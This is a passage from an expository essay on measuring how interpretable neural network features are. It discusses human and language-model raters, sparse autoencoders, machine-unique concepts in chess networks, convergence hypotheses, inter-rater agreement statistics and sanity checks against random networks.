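Interpretability did not correlate significantly with how well the models classify images, divide them into regions or tell objects apart. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated. Six models are too few for such a firm conclusion, because a correlation among six has to reach about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlation between description scores and dividing images into regions was −0.77, just short of that threshold. The data are consistent with no relation, but also with a fairly strong tendency for better models to be harder to understand.

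Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may do so well partly because they develop "superhuman" features, which are effective for the task but which people can't readily understand. This possibility makes low human scores ambiguous, and their data offer some support for it. Models that group things into the same broad categories as people do had more interpretable features, with a correlation of 0.84 for clicks. The concentration of a feature's activations was an even better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91. A feature that responds to indoor lighting, for example, could be active all over a photograph, and people would find it hard to locate even though they know the concept. Low scores on the clicking task therefore can't show whether a feature's concept is unfamiliar to people or its activations are spread out, and with only six models, humanlike categories and concentrated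 activations may well be correlated.

### Matching features to a list of concepts

In 2017, Network Dissection compared single neurons with concepts that people had labelled in images. Klotz and colleagues do the same with sparse autoencoder features, using, for example, bird photographs labelled with the colour, shape and pattern of each part of the bird.

Klotz and colleagues measure how well a feature matches a label with the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the images that activate the feature have the label) and recall (how many of the images with the label activate the feature). F1 is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly, and a feature is active on 40 of them and on nothing else. Precision is 1, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.57, a mediocre match. If a second feature is active on another 40 and on nothing else, counting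 a photograph as positive when either feature is active raises recall to 0.8 and F1 to 0.89. They therefore use a program that adds features to a group one at a time, as long as each addition improves the match.

As in forced choice, a raw score can mislead. An autoencoder with more features is more likely to match a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. When they tested other measures on trained and untrained autoencoders, some barely distinguished the two, and one gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score.

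A good match between a feature and a label may still reflect a coincidence in the data. In one autoencoder design, matches to the bird labels kept improving as the number of features grew, but the matched features became worse at responding when researchers edited only the labelled attribute in an image. Even a better matching method can't evaluate a feature for something that no one has labelled.

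### Language models as stand-in raters

Testing people on every feature would be very expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that it would cost about $25,000 for the roughly seven thousand units of GoogLeNet, a small model by current standards. Automated interpretability uses language models instead of people. One model, the explainer, reads snippets that activate a feature and writes a short description. A second model, the judge, reads the description and predicts which new snippets will activate the feature. The judge's accuracy is the feature's score.

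The case for this substitute depends on how closely its scores match people's. On the intruder task, Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between their own scores on the 56 features and those of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model did the same task as the people, without a written description of the feature. Scores that depend on a written description matched the human intruder scores less closely. The correlation was 0.69 when the judge had to say whether the right tokens were highlighted, and 0.50 when it had to say whether a snippet activates the feature at all. The tasks differ, so the descriptions may not explain the whole gap, but one would expect this pattern if people recognise some features that are hard to describe in a sentence.

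Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *C²R* that their judge, GPT-5-mini, matched people on 97.3 percent of predictions. Three annotators each studied 30 features, wrote their own descriptions and made 450 predictions, 15 per feature. The correlation between human and automated scores for whole features was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 between annotators. This is possible because most features in the study were easy, with an average automated score of around 92 percent, so their scores lay close together. A match rate of 97.3 percent leaves about 12 disagreements per annotator, and each one can move a feature's score by almost 7 points, enough to change its rank. The study shows that GPT-5-mini and people make nearly the same predictions about easy features, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree on which features are hard.

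Agreement is also much lower when the judgment is more subtle. For *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists each decided which of 723 candidate features were valid. The model kept 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common. The paper points out that the model found about three quarters of the features the psychologists accepted. But the psychologists rejected almost two thirds of those the model accepted. The model and the psychologists agreed on 505 of the 723 candidates, whereas rejecting every candidate would have matched the psychologists on 585. The researchers conclude that such models are useful helpers that still need human oversight, and in their final procedure a psychologist checks the model's labels.

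Image models can also stand in for people. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, gave the forced-choice trials from Zimmermann and colleagues to a program that picks whichever new photograph looks most like the examples. The program predicted people's choices moderately well for units in a network's early layers, which respond to colours and textures, and less well for units in later layers. Later layers tend to represent more abstract properties, and photographs that share one don't always look alike.

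A judge that agrees with people on average may still give the same feature quite different scores on different occasions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four choices that researchers make when they compute automated scores: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the language model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. Across two language models and four kinds of score, these choices together always accounted for more of the variation than the autoencoder's design did. In one case, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent and the design for less than 7 percent.

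Some of this variation is legitimate, since a feature that is active mainly in encyclopedia articles may deserve a different score on computer code. But two draws from the same collection should give similar results, and for three of the four scores, the ten or twenty best features in one draw overlapped with those in another no more than expected by chance. Averages over many features were steadier, so automated scores are least reliable for judging whether one particular feature, such as the chess player's, is meaningful. Using more examples per feature should help, and the high correlation that Paulo and Belrose found may be partly due to the 50 trials per feature that they gave Claude.

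### When the concept is not a human one

A language model standing in for human raters has read about far more subjects than any one rater knows. It might recognise that the strings that activate feature 1544 contain encoded text, or that a feature in a protein model corresponds to a structure known only to specialists. In such cases the language model has an advantage over a panel of machine learning researchers, because it can supply a concept that some people have but the panel lacks.

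It is less clear what a stand-in can add when no one has the concept. The explainer has to describe the pattern in existing words (at most 30 in the study by Jin and colleagues), and the judge sees only that description. If the description can't capture the pattern, the feature gets a low score for much the same reason it would from a person.

Intruder detection avoids this bottleneck because the judge sees the examples themselves. A language model could in principle find the intruder using a regularity that no person has noticed, even if the model was trained on human text. But researchers might discount such a result. Paulo and Belrose consider language models valid judges only to the extent that their judgments correlate strongly with people's. Human scores in their data were mostly higher than Claude's, which they welcome as a sign that language models are not finding "convoluted patterns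 in the latent activations that humans cannot find".

Features that a language model can predict but people can't would be the most interesting result for anyone looking for concepts that only a machine has. If people scored 20 percent on a feature and a language model reliably scored 80 percent, the examples would have to share something that people had missed, although it might be only a quirk of the highlighting. A researcher who accepts only judges that agree with people would discard the judge that found it. Such a feature is unlikely to turn up in SmolLM2, a small model trained largely on ordinary text. It is more plausible in a network that plays chess better than any person, but the best judge there might be another chess network, which could group the positions correctly and still be unable to explain what they have in common.

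## What it means for a model's concept to exceed human ones

If a chess network can group the twenty positions correctly and no person can, whether the network has a concept people lack depends on what counts as a concept. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the AlphaZero study, defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. In the paper's example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can find the beaks on birds they have never seen, without needing any facts about feathers.

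Schut and colleagues turn this into a test by asking whether one agent can teach the concept to another and so help it with the task. The learner can be a person or a network, so a concept that no person could learn would still count if a network could learn it.

Other researchers use the word more loosely. For McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a concept is any function that assigns a number to a chess position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) counts any property whose value depends on some function of the machine, from "the machine refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". On that definition every feature is a machine concept, even a meaningless one. The narrower definition suits the rater's problem better because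 it allows that a feature may not be a concept. For example, a feature that responded with perfect consistency to positions with an odd number of pawns would be a concept only if knowing this helped somebody play.

### What people know and what machines know

In 2022, Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, drew human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. Circle H contains human concepts and the abilities that rest on them, and circle M contains the machine equivalents. The overlap, M ∩ H, is shared knowledge, H − M is knowledge only humans have, and M − H is knowledge only machines have, including machine-unique concepts. Schut and colleagues think most interpretability research has looked only at the overlap.

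Their best-known candidate for M − H is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. A surprising move alone is weak evidence of a new concept, since it may just come from looking further ahead.

H can mean what one rater knows or what anybody knows, and much of what one rater doesn't know is ordinary specialist knowledge. Concepts can also match imperfectly. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which reproduces the two circles, predicts that even concepts people and machines seem to share will turn out to differ on close inspection. A model's notion of sentiment, for instance, is not quite the human one. If every small difference counts, almost all of M lies outside H, and M − H is no longer a useful category. It seems more useful to ask whether a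 person who relies on the human concept would often be wrong about the model. A concept also leaves M − H once people learn it, as when grandmasters learn one from AlphaZero.

### New concepts, new combinations and deeper calculation

A program can outplay people using only human knowledge. Early chess engines did this by examining far more lines of play than any player could. Schut and colleagues therefore exclude computing power and count two other sources of superhuman play as superhuman knowledge: new ways of reasoning with what people already know, and knowledge that people do not have.

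Studying a network with the search switched off does not necessarily exclude calculation, because some can happen inside the network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a network that chooses its moves without search and still plays at about 2750 Elo, which is grandmaster level. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network contains information about whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, and that this information becomes easier to extract in successive layers. They suggest that the network has to look ahead a little because AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. Stockfish, a rival engine, searches further during exchanges, so its evaluation of a position doesn't need that information. The same fact about a position can therefore be stored knowledge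 in one program and a result of calculation in another.

A new concept is also hard to distinguish from a new combination of old ones. In one of AlphaZero's plans, White moves a bishop to g5, Black attacks it with a pawn move to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. A grandmaster who studied the position moved the bishop directly to e3, the natural move. The detour matters because the pawn on h6 weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, usually a bad trade, and stand better. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the combination surprised the researchers.

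Many established concepts are also combinations. In a chess fork, for example, one piece attacks two others at once. Anyone who knows what an attack is could work out each fork from scratch, but players treat the fork as its own concept because it recurs and recognising it as a whole saves effort. By that standard, AlphaZero's combination is a new concept if it recurs in many positions and learning it as a unit helps. Describing the combination in words can't settle whether it is new because, as Schut and colleagues point out, any description will make a concept resemble existing ones.

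AI systems proved major open results in mathematics in 2026, but they may not have used new concepts to do so, because a new proof can consist entirely of familiar ideas.

### Five cases that look alike to a rater

If the chess player sees nothing in common among the twenty positions, the feature may still represent a familiar concept that the player has failed to recognise. McGrath and colleagues found a set of positions like this using a linear probe, a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations fitted to predict a known quantity, in this case Stockfish's overall score for a position. In twelve of the positions with the largest errors, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish did, and Black was about to lose the queen. A beginner would understand the loss of a queen, but someone searching twelve crowded boards for a deep strategic theme could easily miss it. *Acquisition of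 Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021, preprint) also shows that such outliers tend to lie close together in activation space, so the network represents them similarly.

A concept may also have no name but still be learnable from examples. In one position from Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king, and most players would attack. AlphaZero moves the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that labels oversimplify it. A player who studied several such positions might learn when to regroup without being able to state a rule. The four grandmasters had to learn this way because nobody gave them labels for the concepts.

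Some concepts may be learnable only by experts. To see why the bishop detours to g5, a player must foresee the queen sacrifice and judge that White stands better after it. Someone who can't make that judgement could memorise the move but wouldn't know where else it works. The grandmaster who missed the idea solved none of four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's solutions. The concept is only a plausible example of one that requires expertise, because no weaker players took part and some of them might have learned it too.

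A concept may also involve too many interacting conditions for any person to hold in mind. For example, a feature might depend on twenty yes-or-no facts about a chess position, with a separate bonus or penalty for each pair of facts that hold together. There are 190 pairs, so predicting the feature could mean adding up 190 numbers. A patient person could do this with a list, but nobody could do it during a game. Real examples are hard to establish. Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who apparently failed to learn a concept about playing for space while behind in material, but they suggest that more examples might have been enough.

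Finally, the feature may be an artefact of the extraction method. Schut and colleagues looked for concept vectors, directions in activation space that separate AlphaZero's preferred line of play from worse ones. Some of the vectors they found applied to only one position. The network's main layers have 16,384 activations each, so many that a direction can separate a few lines of play by accident, without having any meaning for a rater to find.

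An artefact is hardest to distinguish from a concept with too many conditions for a person to learn, because teaching fails in both cases. Another network might still learn the concept and apply it to new positions, whereas an artefact of this kind has nothing that would transfer to them.

### Whether stronger models become harder to read

Researchers disagree about how often raters will encounter concepts unique to machines. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reports a conjecture by Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, but stresses that the account is an interpretation of Olah's views. According to the conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. As models get stronger, their concepts become clearer until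 they reach roughly human level. Beyond that, Olah expects the concepts to stay clear but become alien. If so, human raters would give the strongest models' features lower scores even though the features were no worse.

Olah's evidence for the rising part of the curve was that InceptionV1, an image model, is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Zimmermann and colleagues later found no newer model that was easier to interpret than InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), so their results don't show the rise continuing.

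McGrath and colleagues found that as AlphaZero trained, its activations first became better at predicting Stockfish's measure of threats and later became worse. This fits Olah's curve, but Stockfish's measure is a rough formula written by programmers. A stronger player might depart from it by judging threats more accurately, without using a different concept.

Hubinger suspects that the final drop in interpretability comes from relying on an unaided human overseer rather than from the models themselves. With more capable help, an overseer might find that interpretability keeps rising, or at least levels off. If so, concepts that are alien to a person working alone might still be understandable to a person with AI assistance. This is also a conjecture, and it assumes that the assistance can be trusted and can explain what it finds.

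### Whether different systems converge on the same concepts

Two hypotheses suggest that machine-unique concepts should be fairly rare. According to one, the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world itself favours certain concepts, so very different minds will arrive at much the same ones. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result of this kind for two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Their theorem gives conditions under which one agent's latent must be a function of the other's, which makes translation possible. In the simplest version, two parts of the environment must be independent once the latent is known, and either part alone must be enough to work out the latent. The bias of a coin roughly meets both conditions. Once you know the bias, a thousand tosses carry no further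 information about the next thousand, and either set is enough to estimate the bias fairly closely.

The theorem holds even when its conditions are only approximately true, but it relies on a strong premise, that the model and people make the same predictions. A chess network that evaluates positions better than any player doesn't meet this premise, and such a network is where one would look for machine-unique concepts. Some concepts will also fail the theorem's conditions. For example, AlphaZero's queen sacrifice depends on a single black pawn, and nobody could work out from the rest of the board whether that pawn is on h6. Even when a translation exists, it may involve too many conditions for a person to hold in mind.

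The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as trained networks become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even if one was trained on images and another on text, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. The evidence comes from running matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, through two networks and measuring how similarly the networks arrange them.

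Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that large networks get high similarity scores partly by chance. For measures that compare the whole arrangement, the chance level grows with the ratio of activations per input to the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs to compare, and more pairs make a high best score more likely by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network, so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards similar overall arrangements then largely disappeared. Networks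 still agreed on which inputs are one another's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

That correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying it to the best match over all layers can erase or reverse a trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it turned an upward trend with size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its original direction. They regard convergence of the overall arrangement as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also do not agree on what the networks would be converging to, and that the similarity probably depends on the comparison data as well as on the networks.

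The bigger problem for a rater is that these studies compare networks with other networks, and two networks could share exactly the same concept even if no person has it. Where networks do resemble people, this may be because they learned from photographs people took and sentences people wrote.

Human limitations are a reason to expect people to be the exception. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) argues that people face a specific subset of the problems a machine could face, defined by limitations that most machines do not share. In chess, for example, human players get tired and play against a clock, so when they are ahead they often simplify the position to win quickly and safely. AlphaZero's training did not reward winning sooner, and Schut and colleagues think this may lead it to slow plans that people find hard to learn.

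### Human concepts inside chess networks

AlphaZero is a better test of convergence than most networks because it was trained without human games. McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts in its network, including the components of Stockfish's evaluation and 116 concepts they programmed themselves. For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, typically on 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on 30,000 others. A penalty kept most of the probe's weights at zero. They also applied the probes to the raw board and to the untrained network to tell what training had added.

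AlphaZero had learned many human chess concepts. A probe halfway through the trained network could account for more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The relative piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's evaluations were also close to those in chess books. Since nobody had taught AlphaZero any of this, the results support the idea that models and humans converge on the same concepts, at least for basic ones.

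Convergence was less complete in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which players consider two replies for Black about equally good. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero's network gave one reply 86 to 89 percent of the probability. In the other two, it gave the other reply 89 to 93 percent. Separately trained copies of the same system can therefore share basic concepts but develop different preferences.

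The probes also revealed little about the second half of the network. Scores for most concepts rose over roughly the first ten of twenty layers and then levelled off or fell. When McGrath and colleagues broke down the activations without human labels, most components in the later layers remained unexplained. Some of these could represent machine-unique concepts, but some could also be part of the routine computation for choosing a move.

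Lomasov and colleagues found a steeper decline in their 18-layer searchless network. They probed for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, in expert-labelled positions. The best type of probe was right about 80 to 85 percent of the time in the early layers, but typically only 50 to 65 percent by layer 15. Guessing would score 50 percent if half the positions contain the concept. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that early layers represent chess much as people do and that late layers "drift toward alien representations".

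A fall in probe accuracy has several more ordinary explanations. A network may use a concept in a computation and then discard it. The late layers of a chess network have to select a move, and they may no longer need information about who controls the centre once the network has taken it into account. McGrath and colleagues suggest this explanation for some of the declines in AlphaZero. They also suggest that the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. They compare this to an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original although nobody can see what it shows.

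The probe's design can also lower its score. Suppose a network has one activation for each square, which marks whether the opponent's queen can be captured there. A probe limited to a few activations will cover only the squares where this happens most often, even though the network has the information for every square.

High accuracy in the early layers is just as hard to interpret. Whether a pawn has advanced is visible in the raw board, so a probe could detect it even if the network had computed nothing yet. McGrath and colleagues could check for this because they had probed the raw board and an untrained network. Lomasov and colleagues report no such baseline in their main text, so it is unclear how humanlike the early layers are.

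Their other experiment gives better evidence that the network's concepts differ from human ones. They trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start on shuffled squares. Accuracy for knight outposts, squares where a knight is hard to drive away, fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. An outpost is the same thing in both games, so what the probe detected was partly tied to familiar positions. But the network plays Chess960 far worse than ordinary chess, so its concepts may be poorly developed there rather than alien.

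The steep decline doesn't seem to be a general consequence of strong play. Schut and colleagues found concept vectors for AlphaZero using the same collection of labelled positions that Lomasov and colleagues used. In four of AlphaZero's late layers, activations with the concept scored at least as high as activations without it on 90 to 92 percent of the test data. This test can be easier than classifying each position separately, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. Even so, human strategic concepts were easy to find near the output of a network that plays chess better than any person.

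## Whether agreement between raters tests a feature's quality

One rater may misjudge a feature through carelessness, an odd reading of the instructions or a gap in their knowledge. Fields that depend on human judgement usually deal with this by asking several people separately and measuring how far they agree. High agreement shows that a rating is reliable, because a different rater would have given much the same one. It doesn't show that the rating is valid, meaning that it measures the feature's quality, because raters can all make the same mistake.

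### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who tick boxes at random will match some of the time, so a simple count of matches overstates agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters sort the same items into categories:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each rater assigned categories at random while keeping the same overall frequency for each category. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

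The human check in *From Input to Output* makes a convenient example. The system in that study explains how the inputs that activate a feature are connected with the feature's effect on the output. A feature might become active on words about cats, for instance, and make affectionate words such as "cute" more likely. Two researchers judged whether each explanation was plausible. They gave the same verdict on 37 of 40 features, with a kappa of 0.826. The published figures fit the following counts (or the same counts with passes and fails swapped):

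| | Second researcher: pass | Second researcher: fail |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher: pass | 26 | 2 |
| First researcher: fail | 1 | 11 |

The first researcher passed 28 features (70 percent) and the second passed 27 (67.5 percent). By chance, both would pass a feature 0.70 × 0.675 = 47.25 percent of the time and both would fail it 0.30 × 0.325 = 9.75 percent of the time, so the expected chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.57. The observed agreement is 0.925, so kappa is (0.925 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or 0.826. That is high, although with only 40 features the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.64 to 1.

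Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If the two researchers had passed 36 features together, failed one together and disagreed on the same three, they would still have matched on 37 of 40, but kappa would have been only 0.36. The real sample was chosen to include features with low, middle and high scores from the system, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. Agreement also depends on the question. The same researchers labelled whether each feature's input and output were the same concept, different but connected concepts, or unconnected. They matched on 70 percent of these labels, with a kappa of 0.576.

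Both researchers judged an explanation the system had already written. Deciding whether an explanation fits the evidence is easier than finding one. Two chess players might agree that "the king's shelter has a hole in it" fits twenty positions, though neither would have thought of it alone. High agreement of this kind is therefore weak evidence that raters could have worked out the feature themselves.

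### Scores that are close without agreeing

With more than two raters, or with scores instead of categories, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole pool, regardless of item. In the simplest numerical version, disagreement is the squared difference between the ratings. Alpha is 0 when two ratings of one item are no closer than two ratings of different items.

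In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) had nine people rate a system's written explanations of the parts of two image networks. The raters scored seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness, from 1 to 5. Average alpha was 0.021 for one network and −0.009 for the other. Yet 78.4 percent of paired ratings for the first network and 75.9 percent for the second were within one point of each other, which the paper describes as strong practical agreement.

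When scores bunch around 4, coming within one point of each other is no evidence that raters agree. If raters never read the explanations and drew their scores at random, with 5 percent twos, 20 percent threes, 45 percent fours and 30 percent fives, their average would be 4.0. Two of them would give identical scores 33.5 percent of the time and come within one point 80.5 percent of the time. The real raters averaged 4.01, gave identical scores 32.1 percent of the time and came within one point 78.4 percent of the time.

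Chouman and colleagues attribute the low alpha to expertise, but the gap between experts and beginners looks too small to explain it. Experts scored the explanations 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than beginners did, and a steady gap like this does lower alpha even if everyone agrees on which explanations are better. For the first network, however, 46.3 percent of paired ratings differed by exactly one point and 21.6 percent by two or more, so the average squared difference was at least 0.463 + 4 × 0.216 = 1.33. A steady gap of 0.6 points contributes 0.36, and only when an expert is paired with a beginner.

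The paper also reports Kendall's W, which compares rankings and is therefore unaffected by how strictly each rater scores. On its scale of 0 to 1, the values were 0.260 and 0.083. For nine raters, these correspond to average rank correlations of about 0.17 and −0.03 between pairs of raters. The raters hardly agreed on how to rank the seven qualities, let alone on the scores themselves.

Perhaps the explanations were about equally good. If they all deserve a 4, raters have no real differences to agree about, and alpha will be near zero however careful they are. Similarly, a set of uniformly clear features could have a lower alpha than a mixture of clear features and junk, so a low alpha for a whole set is not evidence against any one feature in it.

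### The argument for agreement as a test

For a single feature, the more useful question is whether raters who work separately arrive at the same description. Matching low scores shouldn't count, since everyone who sees no pattern will agree that there isn't one. With agreement understood in this way, the case for using it as a test runs as follows:

1. A good feature tracks one property.
2. Competent raters who see examples of the feature will recover that property.
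3. So competent raters will agree about a good feature.
4. So if competent raters disagree about a feature, that counts against it.

The claim that a good feature tracks one property is mostly safe, but a feature's input side and output side need not match. The system in *From Input to Output* had reliable accounts of both sides for some features, and in 70.7 percent of those cases the two meanings were not equivalent. A rater who looks mainly at the snippets may write "cats", while another who looks mainly at the output writes "affection". Neither is wrong, and their disagreement doesn't make the feature worse. Clearer instructions, such as telling raters to describe each side separately, would largely solve this problem.

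The claim that competent raters will recover the property is much weaker. They have to possess the concept, think of it and see enough evidence for it. The raters in the study by Marks and colleagues knew what a plural noun was and still tended to overlook such patterns. A rater who lacks the concept is worse off. The clearest example among the five cases that look alike to a rater is a concept too complicated to hold in mind. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because they are likely to lack the same concepts and can agree only on ideas they can grasp.

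The rest of the argument depends on this claim. If competent raters often fail to identify the property that a good feature tracks, they will often disagree about good features, and their disagreement may no longer distinguish good features from bad ones.

### How much agreement is worth

The strength of the evidence depends on how often raters agree about good features and how often they agree about bad ones. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. As an invented example, suppose raters agree on 80 percent of good features and 20 percent of bad ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If a feature is equally likely to be good or bad before it is rated, agreement raises the probability that it is good from 50 to 80 percent, and disagreement lowers it to 20 percent.

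Suppose that raters agree on only 25 percent of the good features and still agree on 20 percent of the bad ones. The likelihood ratio for agreement is then 1.25. Agreement raises the probability that a feature is good to 56 percent, and disagreement lowers it to 48 percent, so we learn almost nothing about a feature's quality from whether raters agree.

The raters in the second example need not be any less competent. Let *h* be the share of good features whose concepts the raters have. Suppose they agree on 80 percent of those, and on 20 percent of the good features whose concepts they lack, the same as for junk. Overall they agree on a share 0.8*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*) of good features, which gives:

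| Good features with familiar concepts | Raters agree on | Probability of "good" after agreement | Probability of "good" after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% of good features | 80% | 20% |
| Half | 50% | 71% | 38% |
| One in twelve | 25% | 56% | 48% |

The same raters, working just as carefully, give strong evidence about one network and almost none about another. Nobody knows *h* for any real network, but it is presumably high for a small language model trained on ordinary text and could be much lower for parts of a chess network that plays better than its raters.

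You can't tell which row applies from the agreement rate alone. In the bottom row, where half the features are good, raters agree on 22.5 percent of all features. They would agree on the same share if they had every concept they needed but only about 4 percent of the features were good. So the same rate could come from an autoencoder that works well but has raters who lack the concepts to judge it, or from an autoencoder that is nearly useless.

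### A good feature that looked like a bad one

Feature 1544, which responds to base64 strings containing encoded text, is the best-documented example of a real feature that looked bad. It was one of three base64 features, all of which made plausible base64 characters more likely to come next.

A rater could see from the snippets that one feature prefers digits without knowing why that preference is useful to the network. The language model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is a sign that the next token won't start with a digit. The feature responds to single digits and adjusts the model's prediction accordingly.

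Feature 1544 was harder because checking whether a base64 string contains text requires decoding it from the right place. Every four characters encode three characters of text. The string "ICAg" decodes to three spaces, but if decoding starts one character later, "CAgI" gives three backspace control characters, which are invisible. A rater who had guessed correctly but started at the wrong character could easily have abandoned the guess. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by searching each example for the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters.

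No one measured agreement between raters on this feature, but before the decoding, one person might have written "base64", another "strings with many capital letters" and a third nothing. Afterwards, all three could have written "base64 that encodes text". The feature didn't change, so any rise in agreement would have reflected what the raters had learned. This case shows that competent people don't always recover the property from the examples, though it can't show how common such features are.

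### Clear features from random networks

The likelihood ratio also depends on how often raters agree about bad features, which may be more than the 20 percent in the example. Researchers can check this using networks that have learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of the same models. In the first version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread. In the second, they did this but kept the trained vectors that represent the input tokens. The third was the model before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each input token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time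 it appeared.

A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder and then used the descriptions to judge whether highlights in new snippets were on the right tokens. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. No people took part, but they would probably also agree on a description that lets a language model find the right tokens.

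A random network can have readable features because they can come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. Suppose that an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, one for each of a few properties of the input. Multiplying it by any fixed table of weights, even a random one, produces a sum of new directions for the same properties, and an autoencoder can then find those directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and left open which effect matters more.

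Bricken and colleagues had reached a different conclusion using their own control, the language model with shuffled weights. In that model they found features for single tokens, but also features that respond to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, which they could not make much sense of. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does. Model size explains part of the difference, because their model had a single layer, and Heap and colleagues also saw a clear gap between trained and random versions of their smallest models. That gap narrowed as the models grew.

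The two studies are also closer than their conclusions suggest, because both found many features for single tokens in the random networks. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was mostly lower and did not rise. Someone who reads the features can notice this difference, but the score for descriptions doesn't reflect it, because "the token 'span'" is an accurate description of a feature active only on that token.

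These features count as bad here, however readable they are, because they belong to networks that do nothing useful. If raters agreed on 60 percent of features like these and still on 80 percent of good ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1.33, and agreement would raise the probability that a feature is good from 50 to only 57 percent.

Chess may be a more favourable case. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from chess games with a trained network than with a random one. They note that a word is usually rare and has meaning by itself, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. A chess feature that raters agree on may therefore be less likely to come from the input alone.

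### Randomising the autoencoder instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and tested three baselines that randomised parts of the autoencoder. The first fixed the decoder, and therefore the direction of every feature, at random values. The second fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, at random values. The third and mildest let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

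For one autoencoder design, automated interpretability gave an average accuracy of 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the mildest baseline. On two other tests, baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 for full training at detecting a known concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one fact in the model's output while leaving others alone. The paper concludes that current tests can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

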